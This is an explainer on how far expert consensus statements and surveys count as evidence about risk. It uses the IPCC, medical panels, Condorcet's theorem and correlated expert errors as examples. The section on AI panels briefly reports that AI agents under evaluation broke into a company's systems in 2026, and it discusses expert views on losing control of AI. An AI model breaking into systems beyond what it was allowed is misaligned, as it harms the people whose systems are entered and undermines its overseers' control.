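# Expert Consensus as Evidence About Risk

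## What does it mean to use expert opinion as evidence about a risk?

Expert consensus is agreement on a claim by a large majority of the people qualified to judge it. Governments, courts, doctors and ordinary readers rely on it when they have to decide how seriously to take a danger they cannot assess themselves, such as a warming climate, a new drug, an ageing dam or a nuclear accident. Experts' opinions mostly reach them in two forms. A consensus statement is a text in which a panel or institution sets out what experts in its field believe. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, writes the best-known ones. In an expert survey, many specialists answer the same questions separately. Either can be evidence that a risk is large or small, but the strength of that evidence varies greatly, and philosophers, psychologists and statisticians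 disagree about how to measure it.

### Why hardly anyone can check

Epistemic dependence means holding a belief for which somebody else has the evidence. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) listed some of his own beliefs of this kind: that smoking causes lung cancer, that nuclear power plants are not safe enough, and that his car kept stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them, and in some cases he doubted that he had the ability. He also believed in relativity, for example, but had struggled unsuccessfully with freshman calculus and was never going to read the papers behind the theory.

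Experts also depend on other experts. Hardwig's main example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. One of them told him that building and improving the equipment had taken about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. Five groups in different places then measured some 300,000 events to isolate the 47 they needed. Many of the authors would not have known how the team had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes in theory that were a large part of the experiment's purpose.

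On Hardwig's account, the layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons to believe the claim. The layperson's reasons concern the expert's training and whether the expert has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig concluded that patients should not diagnose themselves, even after reading up a little on the problem, because their beliefs will be cruder and less reliable than the doctor's. But he allowed that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the answer, is lying, is covering for colleagues or is giving way to pressure from the rest of the field. Where the best experts disagree, he thought the layperson should suspend belief if possible.

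Hardwig denied that a reason of this kind is evidence for the claim. He argued that the case for a link between smoking and cancer gets no stronger when one more layperson learns that oncologists have made that case. That is true of the oncologists' case, but evidence can also be relative to a person. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a fact is evidence for a hypothesis, relative to a particular person, if learning it raises that person's probability for the hypothesis. An oncologist's opinion plainly can do this for someone who has never seen the data. Hardwig's objection is still useful as a warning against double counting. A reader who has studied the data and then hears an opinion based on the same data does not have two separate pieces of evidence.

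### Three things that people call "what the experts think"

Climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet, largely because the claim has held up under many different kinds of tests. In *Scientific consensus needs dissent*, the philosopher Miriam Solomon describes the historian Naomi Oreskes's argument for trusting this consensus. Oreskes looked at the peer-reviewed literature and found that the people who publicly reject the consensus have not contributed to that literature, whatever degrees they hold in other subjects. Solomon adds that consensus is not certainty, but she thinks experts are more likely to be right than non-experts and counts their agreement with one another as some further evidence.

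Expert panels often have to answer before the relevant tests are done. In 1956, when people needed to know how much radiation was safe, the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. Leading geneticists had drafted it as a consensus statement, although they disagreed a good deal about the safe level. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, describes this as a case of experts masking their differences. Even when a panel is candid, its consensus in such a situation is a judgement that involves interpreting incomplete data and, to some extent, weighing what to say in the meantime. Equally competent people could have interpreted the same data differently.

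An average of individual guesses does not require the experts to agree. A researcher asks several hundred specialists for the probability of some rare or unprecedented event and reports the median or mean answer. Miller borrows a term for this from the sociologist Steve Fuller, who calls it an accidental consensus when people reach the same view separately, each for their own reasons. Fuller's standard case is a poll, and he complains that pollsters do not check whether everyone understood the question in the same way, so a change of wording may change how much agreement they find. This does not make survey averages worthless, but a newspaper that writes "scientists believe there is a 5% chance" makes a collection of separate guesses sound like a finding.

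### Shares, probabilities and averages

A probability is a number from 0 to 100% that expresses how likely something is, or how strongly a person expects it. The share of experts who accept a claim is also a percentage, so the two are easy to confuse. The well-known 97% figure from surveys of climate scientists is the share who agree that humans are causing global warming. It does not mean that this claim has a 97% chance of being true, or that there is a 3% chance that the climate is not at risk.

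The share of experts who accept a claim can be higher or lower than the probability that the claim is true. Suppose that 97 out of 100 engineers think a dam will survive the next flood, but each of the 97 would put the chance at only 70%. Now suppose that 97 out of 100 chemists accept a result that laboratories have confirmed hundreds of times. The three dissenters do not lower its probability to 97%, because a few experts can be expected to dissent even when the evidence is very good. Miller calculates that if each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of coming to believe a claim, the chance that all 100 will believe it is only about 0.6%, while the chance that 90 or more will is nearly 99%. A headcount also leaves out how the experts reached their views. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2016), in *Public reception of climate science*, point to formal results in philosophy on how truth relates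 to the reliability of sources and their independence from one another, neither of which can be inferred from a percentage.

An average can hide disagreement among experts. If nine experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30%, 60% and 90%, the median (the middle answer when they are ranked by size) is 5%, and the mean (their sum divided by the number of answers) is about 22%. Nine experts who all answered 5% would have the same median, but they would share a view, while the first group includes one member who thinks the catastrophe is nearly certain and two who put the chance at one in a thousand. In one large survey, AI researchers gave a median of 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction. A reader who sees only that figure cannot tell whether the researchers agreed or were as divided as the first group.

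Wide disagreement is itself informative. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, a review of expert judgement in safety engineering, treat agreement between experts as a prerequisite for accuracy. If nine people measure one quantity and their answers run from 0.1% to 90%, most of them must be a long way off, whatever the true value is. (The reverse does not hold, of course. Nine people can agree and all be wrong.)

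A probability estimate can be judged by its accuracy and its calibration. Rae and Alexander compare estimating a risk with guessing the number of marbles in a jar. If the jar holds 250, a guess of 240 is more accurate than a guess of 230. An estimator can also give a range and claim that such ranges contain the true number 90% of the time. If they do, the estimator is well calibrated; if they contain it less often, the estimator is overconfident. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so about one in twenty of the events that a forecaster gives a 5% chance should occur. For unprecedented events, there is no large set of similar forecasts to check. If a single catastrophe fails to happen, that outcome is compatible with an estimate of 0.1%, 5% or 60%.

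### From testimony to a new probability

Probability theory offers a simple rule for changing one's mind on hearing an expert, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A horse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning, to borrow the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, has a 7 in 12 chance. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Bayes's rule, in its odds form, is then:

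posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds that the claim is true before hearing the testimony, and the posterior odds are the listener's odds afterward. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the testimony if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a chemical is dangerous, and then a panel of toxicologists says that it is. The listener judges that the panel would be 20 times more likely to say this if the chemical were dangerous than if it were not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 20 gives odds of 20 to 9, or a probability of about 69%.

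The number 20 would most naturally come from a track record. If panels like this one have raised the alarm over 80% of the chemicals that proved dangerous and 4% of those that proved safe, the ratio is 80 divided by 4. Doctors evaluate a diagnostic test the same way, dividing its rate of true positives by its rate of false positives. If the panel still caught 80% of the dangerous chemicals but raised the alarm over 40% of the safe ones, the ratio would drop to 2, and the same warning from the toxicologists should move the listener only from 10% to about 18%. The starting point also matters. Someone who began at 1% and heard the warning from the more accurate panel would end up at about 17%.

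In *The Influence of Validation Data on Logical and Scientific Interpretations*, Lund and Iyer (2024), statisticians at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, make this point about forensic experts in court. They object to what they call "Deferential Bayes", in which a juror multiplies their own prior odds by the likelihood ratio that the expert announces. The expert's ratio describes how strongly the fingerprint or fibre bears on the case, but the juror needs a ratio for the fact that this expert made this statement. If two examiners make the same statement, but one has made no errors in a long run of realistic tests and the other has made several errors in a few tests, the first examiner's statement deserves more weight. This is in some tension with Hardwig's advice to defer, but less than it seems, since a juror who consults an examiner's test results is also looking for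 good reasons to think that the examiner knows.

In two experiments reported in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Harris, Hahn and colleagues, 2015), people's ratings of how convincing an expert-backed claim was broadly fitted a Bayesian model based on the expert's expertise and trustworthiness. *The bi-directional relationship between source characteristics and message content* found that people also revise their opinion of a source's reliability according to how expected its claim is. This isn't irrational in itself, but it means that an expert who warns of something unheard-of may lose credibility by doing so.

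Mizrahi thinks the ratio is almost always close to 1. He argues that arguments from expert opinion are weak in general, because studies of expert performance suggest that a claim is not significantly more likely to be true because an expert judges it true. This seems too sweeping, since a record of poor forecasts in one field is little reason to doubt a structural engineer's arithmetic. Botting (2018), replying to Mizrahi, adds that an expert who makes a prediction under uncertainty is not expressing outright belief, but may still give the listener a strong reason to adopt the weaker attitude that the expert does express. For example, a volcanologist who puts the chance of an eruption this year at 10% has not said that the volcano will erupt, so a quiet year does not refute the estimate. Because an estimate like this is a probability, it can also push different people in opposite directions.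 A listener who trusts an estimate of 5% should be alarmed if they had put the danger at one in a thousand, and reassured if they had put it at 50%.

### Would they say this if it were false, and could they know?

David Hume wrote that if someone told him they had seen a dead man come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that the event had happened or that the witness should "either deceive or be deceived" (Fordham University's *Modern History Sourcebook* reprints the passage, which is about miracles). When a scientist gives an opinion about a risk, the size of the likelihood ratio depends on much the same two things, the scientist's honesty and competence.

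Miller reports a test by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, under which a second expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the expert is more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever a guru says therefore adds no evidence. The geneticists of 1956 had two motives for presenting a united view that had no bearing on which doses were safe. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim radiation safety as their own subject, and they believed that the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. They would probably have shown much the same unity whatever the truth about low doses, so their unity was weak evidence. Motives can also make testimony stronger evidence. A manufacturer's own engineer would presumably not often call a safe product dangerous, so such a warning is stronger evidence of danger. Judging whether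 experts would say the same thing if it were false does not require a degree in the subject. *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011) argues that laypeople can judge who is trustworthy, and whether the trustworthy agree, even on a matter as technical as climate change.

Rae and Alexander describe three ways in which an expert might foresee an accident better than other people: by having information that others lack, by understanding the causes, or by being good at forecasting in general. An engineer who tells people to keep off a bridge has the second advantage, because the strength of steel and the weight of traffic are well understood and the engineer can calculate the risk from them. All three advantages are weakest where there are few relevant data and nobody understands the causes well, which is true of many of the risks people most want experts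 to judge. Even sincere experts will give much the same answer whether or not the danger is real if they have no way to tell the difference. The likelihood ratio will then be close to 1, and a listener who started at 10% should stay near 10% however many experts there are.

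## How are scientific consensus statements made?

Whether a panel would issue the same warning about something harmless depends partly on who chooses its members and who must agree to the wording. Panels differ widely on both. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has one of the most elaborate procedures, and the governments that use its reports take part at several stages.

### How the IPCC writes a report

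The IPCC assesses published climate research and does none of its own. Every five to seven years, it recruits several hundred volunteer scientists to write an assessment in three volumes, which cover the physical science, the impacts of warming and ways to limit it. According to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, work begins with a meeting of nominated experts, who draft an outline for the member governments to approve.

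Governments and observer organisations then nominate authors, and an elected committee called the Bureau chooses among them. In August 2025, the IPCC announced that the Bureau had appointed 664 people from 3,771 nominees for the seventh assessment, which is now under way. Under the IPCC's (2013) procedures, author teams should reflect the range of scientific views and include people from developing countries and some who are new to the process. The Bureau may also choose experts whom nobody nominated but whose publications it knows. Governments still have a good deal of influence over who is in the pool. *Order of Scientific Assessment*, a critical study of the IPCC's practice, notes that the process is largely closed to the scientists who produce climate knowledge until the letters inviting nominations go out.

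The authors send their first draft to outside experts, who volunteer as reviewers and need only show relevant expertise. They then revise it and add a draft of the Summary for Policymakers, the short document that most officials and journalists read. Governments and experts both comment on this version. Each chapter has at least two review editors, who did not help write it and who check that the authors have considered every comment. The IPCC eventually publishes all the comments with the authors' replies. Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written* calls this process more open than the peer review of the articles the reports are based on. The authors do not have to agree on everything. Where competing views have significant scientific support, the rules require them to identify those views and give the arguments for them.

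In the last step, which is unusual, government delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers line by line, in dialogue with the authors, until they agree on the text. The IPCC calls this "approval". The full chapters get only "acceptance", which means that governments regard them as comprehensive, objective and balanced but have not negotiated the wording. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, and the delegates consult the lead authors to ensure this. But authors may also change a chapter after its acceptance to match the approved summary, if they list the changes.

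Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, compared several of the United Nations' science panels. They found that line-by-line approval by governments slows the IPCC down and brings political negotiation into a scientific summary, so governments may shape what it emphasises or softens. In return, the summary has the endorsement of 195 governments. Oil exporters and low-lying island states both take part in the approval and have opposite interests in how alarming the summary sounds, so a warning that both accept is unlikely to be exaggerated to suit one of them. The absence of a warning is much weaker evidence of safety, since a determined delegation may have kept it out.

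Governments also control the IPCC's budget and calendar. In early December 2026 they agreed a 2027 budget that allows work on the seventh assessment to continue, but they again put off deciding when its three volumes will appear, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). They had failed to settle the timing at six in-person meetings in a row. They disagree over whether all three volumes should be ready for the next "global stocktake", an official review of progress on climate change that ends in 2028. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, called the IPCC's announcement of the budget deal "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work will continue under very difficult conditions.

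### What "likely" means in an IPCC report

IPCC authors grade their main findings on two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). The likelihood scale puts probabilities into words:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
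| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a "likely" outcome may have any probability from about two-thirds upwards. Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95% or more.

The confidence scale describes how well a finding is supported. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a confidence level from very low to very high. These levels are qualitative, so "high confidence" does not stand for any particular probability. Authors should give the likelihood of an outcome only if they have high or very high confidence in the basis for it. If they do not know, they should say that the evidence is limited rather than write "about as likely as not".

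The IPCC has stated its best-known finding with increasing certainty since 2001. That year it wrote that greenhouse gases were "likely" to have caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. In 2007 it changed this to "very likely", and in 2013 it wrote that human influence was "extremely likely" to be the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. In 2021 it wrote that humans had unequivocally warmed the planet. It gave no probability, which its guidance permits when the evidence is overwhelming.

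Author groups have not always used the scales in the same way. According to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010), the physical-science group mostly used likelihood in the 2007 assessment, while the impacts group mixed likelihood with confidence. The 2010 guidance was meant to fix this. In it, Mastrandrea and colleagues also warned that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that authors may stay too close to the numbers in earlier reports. They suggested that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. This step gives a drafting committee the separate answers that a survey collects automatically.

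### Medical panels: neutral judges and specialists

From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) produced consensus statements on medical treatments and tests at conferences that lasted a few days. Each conference had a panel of perhaps a dozen people, and the organisers excluded anyone who had a financial interest in the question or had taken a public position on it. The panel listened to researchers and to questions from the audience for about a day and a half, then wrote a statement, often working late into the night. It read the draft aloud on the third morning, revised it and spoke to the press.

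Solomon, in *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), argued that these NIH conferences usually came too late to serve their official purpose of resolving scientific disputes. By the time a panel met, the evidence had generally settled the matter and researchers already agreed. For example, when a panel recommended antibiotics in 1994 for patients with ulcers and the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori*, specialists were already convinced, although many ordinary doctors had not yet changed their practice. A 1997 panel did address an unresolved dispute, over routine mammograms for women in their forties, but its statement did not end the argument.

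If Solomon is right, an NIH statement seldom gave specialists any new evidence. It could still be good evidence for a family doctor who had not followed the trials, because the panel was mostly reporting an existing agreement and had nothing to gain from doing so. But the neutrality rule excluded many of the people who knew the subject best.

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes a working group of specialists for each of its monographs. The group meets in Lyon for about a week to review studies of humans, animals and biological mechanisms. It then decides whether a substance or activity is carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (Group 2A), possibly carcinogenic (Group 2B) or not classifiable (Group 3).

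These groups rank the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer, which toxicologists call a hazard, and not the risk, which is how much cancer it causes at the doses people get. Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1. When IARC classified processed meat in 2015, its working group estimated that eating 50 grams a day raises the risk of bowel cancer by about 18%, which would raise a lifetime risk of 5% to about 6%. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by fifteen or more. Concluding from their shared group that processed meat is as dangerous as smoking would be a misreading of a sound consensus.

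### The new panels on artificial intelligence

The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. About a hundred experts worked on the first full edition, published in January 2025, and a second followed in February 2026. Some thirty governments nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had full discretion over the content. On some questions, they reported disagreement among experts. In the first edition, they wrote that some experts considered it implausible that humans would lose control of AI within the next several years, others considered it likely, and a third group saw a modest likelihood that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe.

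The United Nations General Assembly set up a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. It has 40 members and is to report every year. Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa, so the two bodies are not entirely separate sources. The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, covering seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on the economy, human rights and children's safety. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the panel said governments may get clear evidence only after they have lost the chance to use it, which is a problem for anyone who waits for a firm consensus.

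The panel's next publication came out much faster than an IPCC report could. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the panel published a brief on the incident, which it summarised in a press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The panel concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that humans could reliably control AI agents, particularly more capable ones. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also declined to treat the uncertainty as a sign that the systems would stay controllable. Velasco and colleagues had argued that a subject like AI needs faster reports than traditional panels produce. Faster reports are likely to be checked less, and the panel did issue this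 brief as an advance, unedited version.

### Counting papers and polling scientists

Researchers can also measure agreement without asking a panel to declare it. In 2004, Oreskes published an analysis of 928 abstracts of articles on global climate change from scientific journals between 1993 and 2003. Three-quarters of the abstracts explicitly or implicitly accepted that humans were changing the climate, and none rejected the claim. The rest dealt with methods or ancient climates and took no position.

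John Cook and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in 2013, with 11,944 abstracts. About two-thirds took no position on human-caused warming, about a third endorsed it and fewer than 1% rejected it. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97% endorsed it. The abstracts that took no position don't show that the real consensus is only a third, as some critics have said, because someone writing about coral growth has no reason to restate the cause of global warming. Cook and colleagues also asked scientists to rate their own papers in full. A much larger share of these papers took a position, and about 97% of those agreed. A better objection is that most of the endorsing abstracts only implied that humans cause warming and did not say how much of it was due to humans. The count is good evidence that climate researchers accept human-caused warming, but weak evidence of how bad they expect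 the warming to be.

Peter Vickers, a philosopher at Durham University, wants to gauge scientific opinion by asking scientists directly. He first asked Durham scientists whether colours exist in the external world. According to the magazine Coda Story, the question started a fierce argument about meanings and produced almost no usable data. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes an easier attempt, made in June 2023. The team invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to a single statement, that science has put it "beyond reasonable doubt" that a virus causes COVID-19. Nearly every invitation came from someone at the scientist's own institution, and the survey took about ten seconds. The team received 6,807 replies, a response rate of 34%, which is high for a poll of this kind. Of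 those who replied, 93.2% agreed.

Surprisingly, nearly 7% of scientists would not agree that a virus causes COVID-19. A lack of relevant expertise does not seem to be the reason, since 93.5% of the physicists agreed. One participant said that the virus triggers the disease but that lifestyle and other illnesses also cause it. Vickers and colleagues suspect that others think nothing in science is beyond reasonable doubt, or enjoy being contrary.

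The wording mattered in Argentina, where only 78% of respondents from the national research council, CONICET, had agreed. The team asked again, using a new Spanish sentence that scientific evidence "shows us" that a virus causes COVID-19. This time 142 of 143 respondents agreed and one was neutral. Part of the rise may reflect a real difference between the two statements, since the new one is arguably weaker, but the Argentine scientists did not doubt that a virus causes COVID-19.

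The team responds by treating 93% as a baseline. If a well-established fact gets 93% agreement in this kind of poll, another statement with the same "beyond reasonable doubt" wording shouldn't need more to count as a solid consensus. The 93% figure is below the 95% that Vickers has elsewhere proposed as part of a test for settled science. Agreement stood at 95.2% halfway through the poll and fell after a reminder went out, so slower respondents seem to have agreed less often, and the two-thirds who never replied may hold different views again.

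James Ladyman, a philosopher of science at the University of Bristol, objected to the idea before the poll took place. He told Coda Story that science is "not a flat structure where people vote". Scientists reach consensus through conferences, meetings and journals. When a scientific institution wants to take a position, it usually asks a subcommittee to write a report detailing its inquiry.

Vickers could accept all of that, because he wants outsiders to be able to see what scientists think after debating at conferences and in journals, not to settle scientific questions by vote. Ladyman's objection has more force against careless use of the results. A percentage doesn't include the scientists' reasons, and it gives a physicist's answer the same weight as a virologist's. That made little difference for a fact as well known as the cause of COVID-19, but it could matter a great deal for the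 safety of a new pesticide.

Ladyman also doubted that people who reject human-caused climate change would care how many scientists accept it. Vickers pointed to a study in the Czech Republic, where many people thought that only about half of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. After researchers told participants that 90% of 9,650 doctors trusted them, vaccination rose. His network, the IASC, has since grown to 80 provisionally committed institutions.

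### What the search for agreement does to a report

A united panel tends to have more influence than a divided one, so its members have a reason to give way. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) describes this pressure in the expert commissions that advise the governments of Norway and Sweden. In *Masking Disagreement among Experts* (2006), the philosopher John Beatty showed how it can affect a consensus statement, using the geneticists' united report on radiation of 1956 as his example. He argues that such a statement expresses what the members have agreed to let stand as the group's position, which may not be what any one of them believes. Once they have agreed, a member who dissents in public lets the others down, so the real range of opinion may stay hidden for years.

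A panel can also understate a danger without hiding anything. *Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) argued that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama" because they value restraint and scepticism and demand more evidence for a dramatic claim than for a dull one. The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets is a good example. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 9 to 88 cm by 2100. In 2007 it projected a rise of 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, although glaciers in Greenland and West Antarctica had recently been speeding up.

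The IPCC's 2007 range left out any future rapid change in ice flow because the IPCC did not think it understood the process well enough to quantify it. It said so, and added that faster flow might contribute another 10 to 20 cm and that it could not rule out more. But many readers looked only at the range and took 59 cm for the worst case. The drop from 88 cm came partly from this caution and partly from better information about some of the other contributions. Still, when the IPCC included an estimate of changes in ice flow in 2013, the top of its range for 2100 was 98 cm. Other researchers have tried to fill the same gap by asking ice specialists separately for probabilities.

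IPCC statements are not always cautious. The 2007 assessment also wrongly stated that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035, and the error got through every round of review. So readers can't correct IPCC projections by adding a fixed amount. It makes more sense to find out what a projected range leaves out. An effect may be omitted because nobody could agree on a number for it, which is very different from finding that the number is zero.

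Consensus reports have advantages that polls lack. Wright imagines two experts, Iris and Jill, neither of whom can rule out every alternative to a hypothesis. Jill may have an argument against one alternative that uses facts Iris already knows but had never put together, and Iris may be able to do the same for Jill. After talking, they can both accept the hypothesis for good reasons, whereas a poll taken beforehand would have found them both unsure. A report also explains its conclusions. The IPCC asks its authors for a "traceable account" of how they got from the evidence to each key finding, so critics can attack a particular step, which they can't do with the median of several hundred private guesses. Agreed texts also help in public arguments, because a common way to discredit experts' advice is to claim that they disagree.

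In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), Beatty and Alfred Moore argued that a panel can keep most of these benefits without pretending to be unanimous. The members would agree to let one position stand as the group's because they had argued it out properly, and the report would state that a minority still disagreed. Beatty and Moore thought such a report deserves more trust than a unanimous one, because the majority had to defend its reasons against people it could not dismiss.

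## When is agreement among experts a sign that they are right?

The majority on a panel can answer its critics in good faith and still be wrong. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how the size of a group affects the chance that its majority is right. People who treat agreement as evidence of truth usually start from his theorem, and most later disputes are about its assumptions.

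### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, above one half. He also assumed independence, meaning that one member's chance of being right stays the same whether or not the others are right. Under these assumptions, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

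Suppose each judge is right 60% of the time. On a panel of three, all three will be right 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and exactly two will be right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. A majority of 11 such judges is right about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. On average, about 61 of the 101 judges will be right, and chance seldom brings that number below the 51 needed for a majority.

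If each judge is right less than half the time, the same arithmetic makes the majority less reliable than a single judge. A majority of 101 judges who are each right 40% of the time will be right only about 2% of the time. Even competent people may be right less than half the time on some kinds of question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the example of trials in which the witnesses seem honest but are lying.

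Bigger groups can also do worse if the new members know less. An expert who is right 90% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the majority is right only about 79% of the time.

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but they may all have seen the same evidence or learned the same methods. If one of them is right, the evidence was probably good, which makes it more likely that the others are right too. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argued that shared evidence is normal in court and in many expert panels. A new member of such a panel adds another interpretation of the evidence but no new facts.

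Suppose that on nine questions out of ten the evidence is good and each expert is right 70% of the time. On the tenth, the evidence is misleading and each is right only 20% of the time. Overall, each expert is right 65% of the time. If their errors were independent, a majority of 101 experts would be right 99.9% of the time. Here, though, the majority will get nearly all the questions with good evidence right and nearly all the others wrong, so it will be right about 90% of the time. A majority of a million experts would do no better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem in which large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible.

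### How many independent experts is a survey worth?

Estimates of a quantity have the same problem. When a researcher averages many of them, the experts' individual errors largely cancel, because some are too high and others too low. Averaging doesn't remove correlated errors, which experts share because they rely on the same data, training or assumptions.

Statisticians measure the overlap by the correlation, r, between any two experts' errors. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If n experts have errors with the same variance, s², the variance of their average is s² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For independent experts, it would be s² divided by the number of experts. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts whose average would be equally precise:

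effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts | 100 experts | 2,778 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 2,778 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The survey in which AI researchers gave a median of 5% for outcomes as bad as human extinction had 2,778 respondents in all. If estimates have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, an average of 2,778 of them is worth about ten independent estimates, and an average of the first hundred is already worth about nine. However many people answer, the effective number of independent estimates can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that even dependence that looks modest can greatly reduce precision, and that the value of consulting one more source may fall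 very quickly.

The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration. Nobody knows the real value for a risk like this, because measuring it would mean comparing many such estimates with the truth. The spread of the answers does not reveal it either, since answers can scatter widely around a centre that is far from the truth.

A large survey is still useful for finding out what a field thinks, because a mistake that the whole field shares is part of the opinion being measured. With 2,778 respondents drawn at random, a researcher can estimate the share of a field that holds some view to within about two percentage points, compared with about thirty points for ten respondents. But the formula limits how much that precision helps in estimating the risk itself.

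### Witnesses with the same teachers

In Skeptic's *Who Should You Trust?* (2024), Anthony Fowler, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is sceptical of expert consensus because experts' errors can be correlated. Dentists, for example, sat through the same lectures, can read the same studies and go to the same conventions. Most of them may never have read a study about sugarless gum, and may recommend it because they have heard that other dentists do. People who hear that four out of five dentists recommend the gum imagine that each one has examined the evidence. Relying on colleagues is sensible for a busy dentist, but it can lead a whole profession to a wrong answer without anyone noticing.

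Studies can share errors too. Dozens have linked diet soda to obesity, diabetes and heart attacks. Fowler points out that people may switch to diet soda because they are already obese or diabetic, and that people with a sweet tooth may drink more of it and eat more dessert. If all the studies have this flaw, a hundred of them provide little more evidence of harm than one does.

Fowler is right that the five dentists are not independent witnesses, but their agreement is still useful evidence for a person who knows nothing about gum. The shared training that correlates their errors is also much of what makes them more reliable than other people, so even if their five opinions are worth only one, the reader has gained an expert's opinion. Fowler says that people should believe in evolution because the evidence is strong, not because biologists agree on it, but evaluating that evidence would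 take a reader a few years. His suggestion to ask whether a journal would have published a study if it had found the opposite is more practical.

Independence does not guarantee reliability either. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement is a better guide to truth when the experts think for themselves, but Wright found a flaw in it. Dellsén assumed that a more independent group and a less independent one are equally likely to agree on a hypothesis if it is true. Since the less independent group agrees more often in general, this assumes that all of its extra agreement is on falsehoods. If the two groups are instead equally likely to agree on a false hypothesis, the less independent group's agreement is the better guide to truth.

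Wright still thinks that experts should make up their own minds, because they can then criticise a hypothesis from more directions. This only works if they know different things. Ten identical experts who decide separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. If the question is how a policy will affect long-term unemployment, three macroeconomists from the US Federal Reserve are more likely to miss the same mistake than a panel of one such macroeconomist, an experimental economist and a quantitative sociologist.

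### Miller's three conditions

According to Miller, the members of a group may agree because they know the answer, but also because they were lucky, share a bias or want to present a united front, as the geneticists of 1956 did. He argues that a consensus is likely to rest on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation for it. He proposes three conditions for ruling out the other explanations, each of which a consensus can meet to varying degrees.

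The experts must share standards, so that they are really agreeing about the same thing. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they all use the same mathematics, so they agree on the theory's empirical content. The consensus document from the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo is a doubtful case. According to one account that Miller cites, the parties could accept it because they were free to interpret terms such as "women's empowerment" and "family planning" in their own ways.

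Miller also requires that several lines of evidence support the same conclusion and that the experts are not ignoring contrary evidence. The link between smoking and lung cancer meets this condition, because studies of smokers, experiments on animals and the chemistry of smoke all support it. The old consensus that excess stomach acid caused ulcers did not, because it lasted about thirty years despite repeated challenges from people who suspected bacteria.

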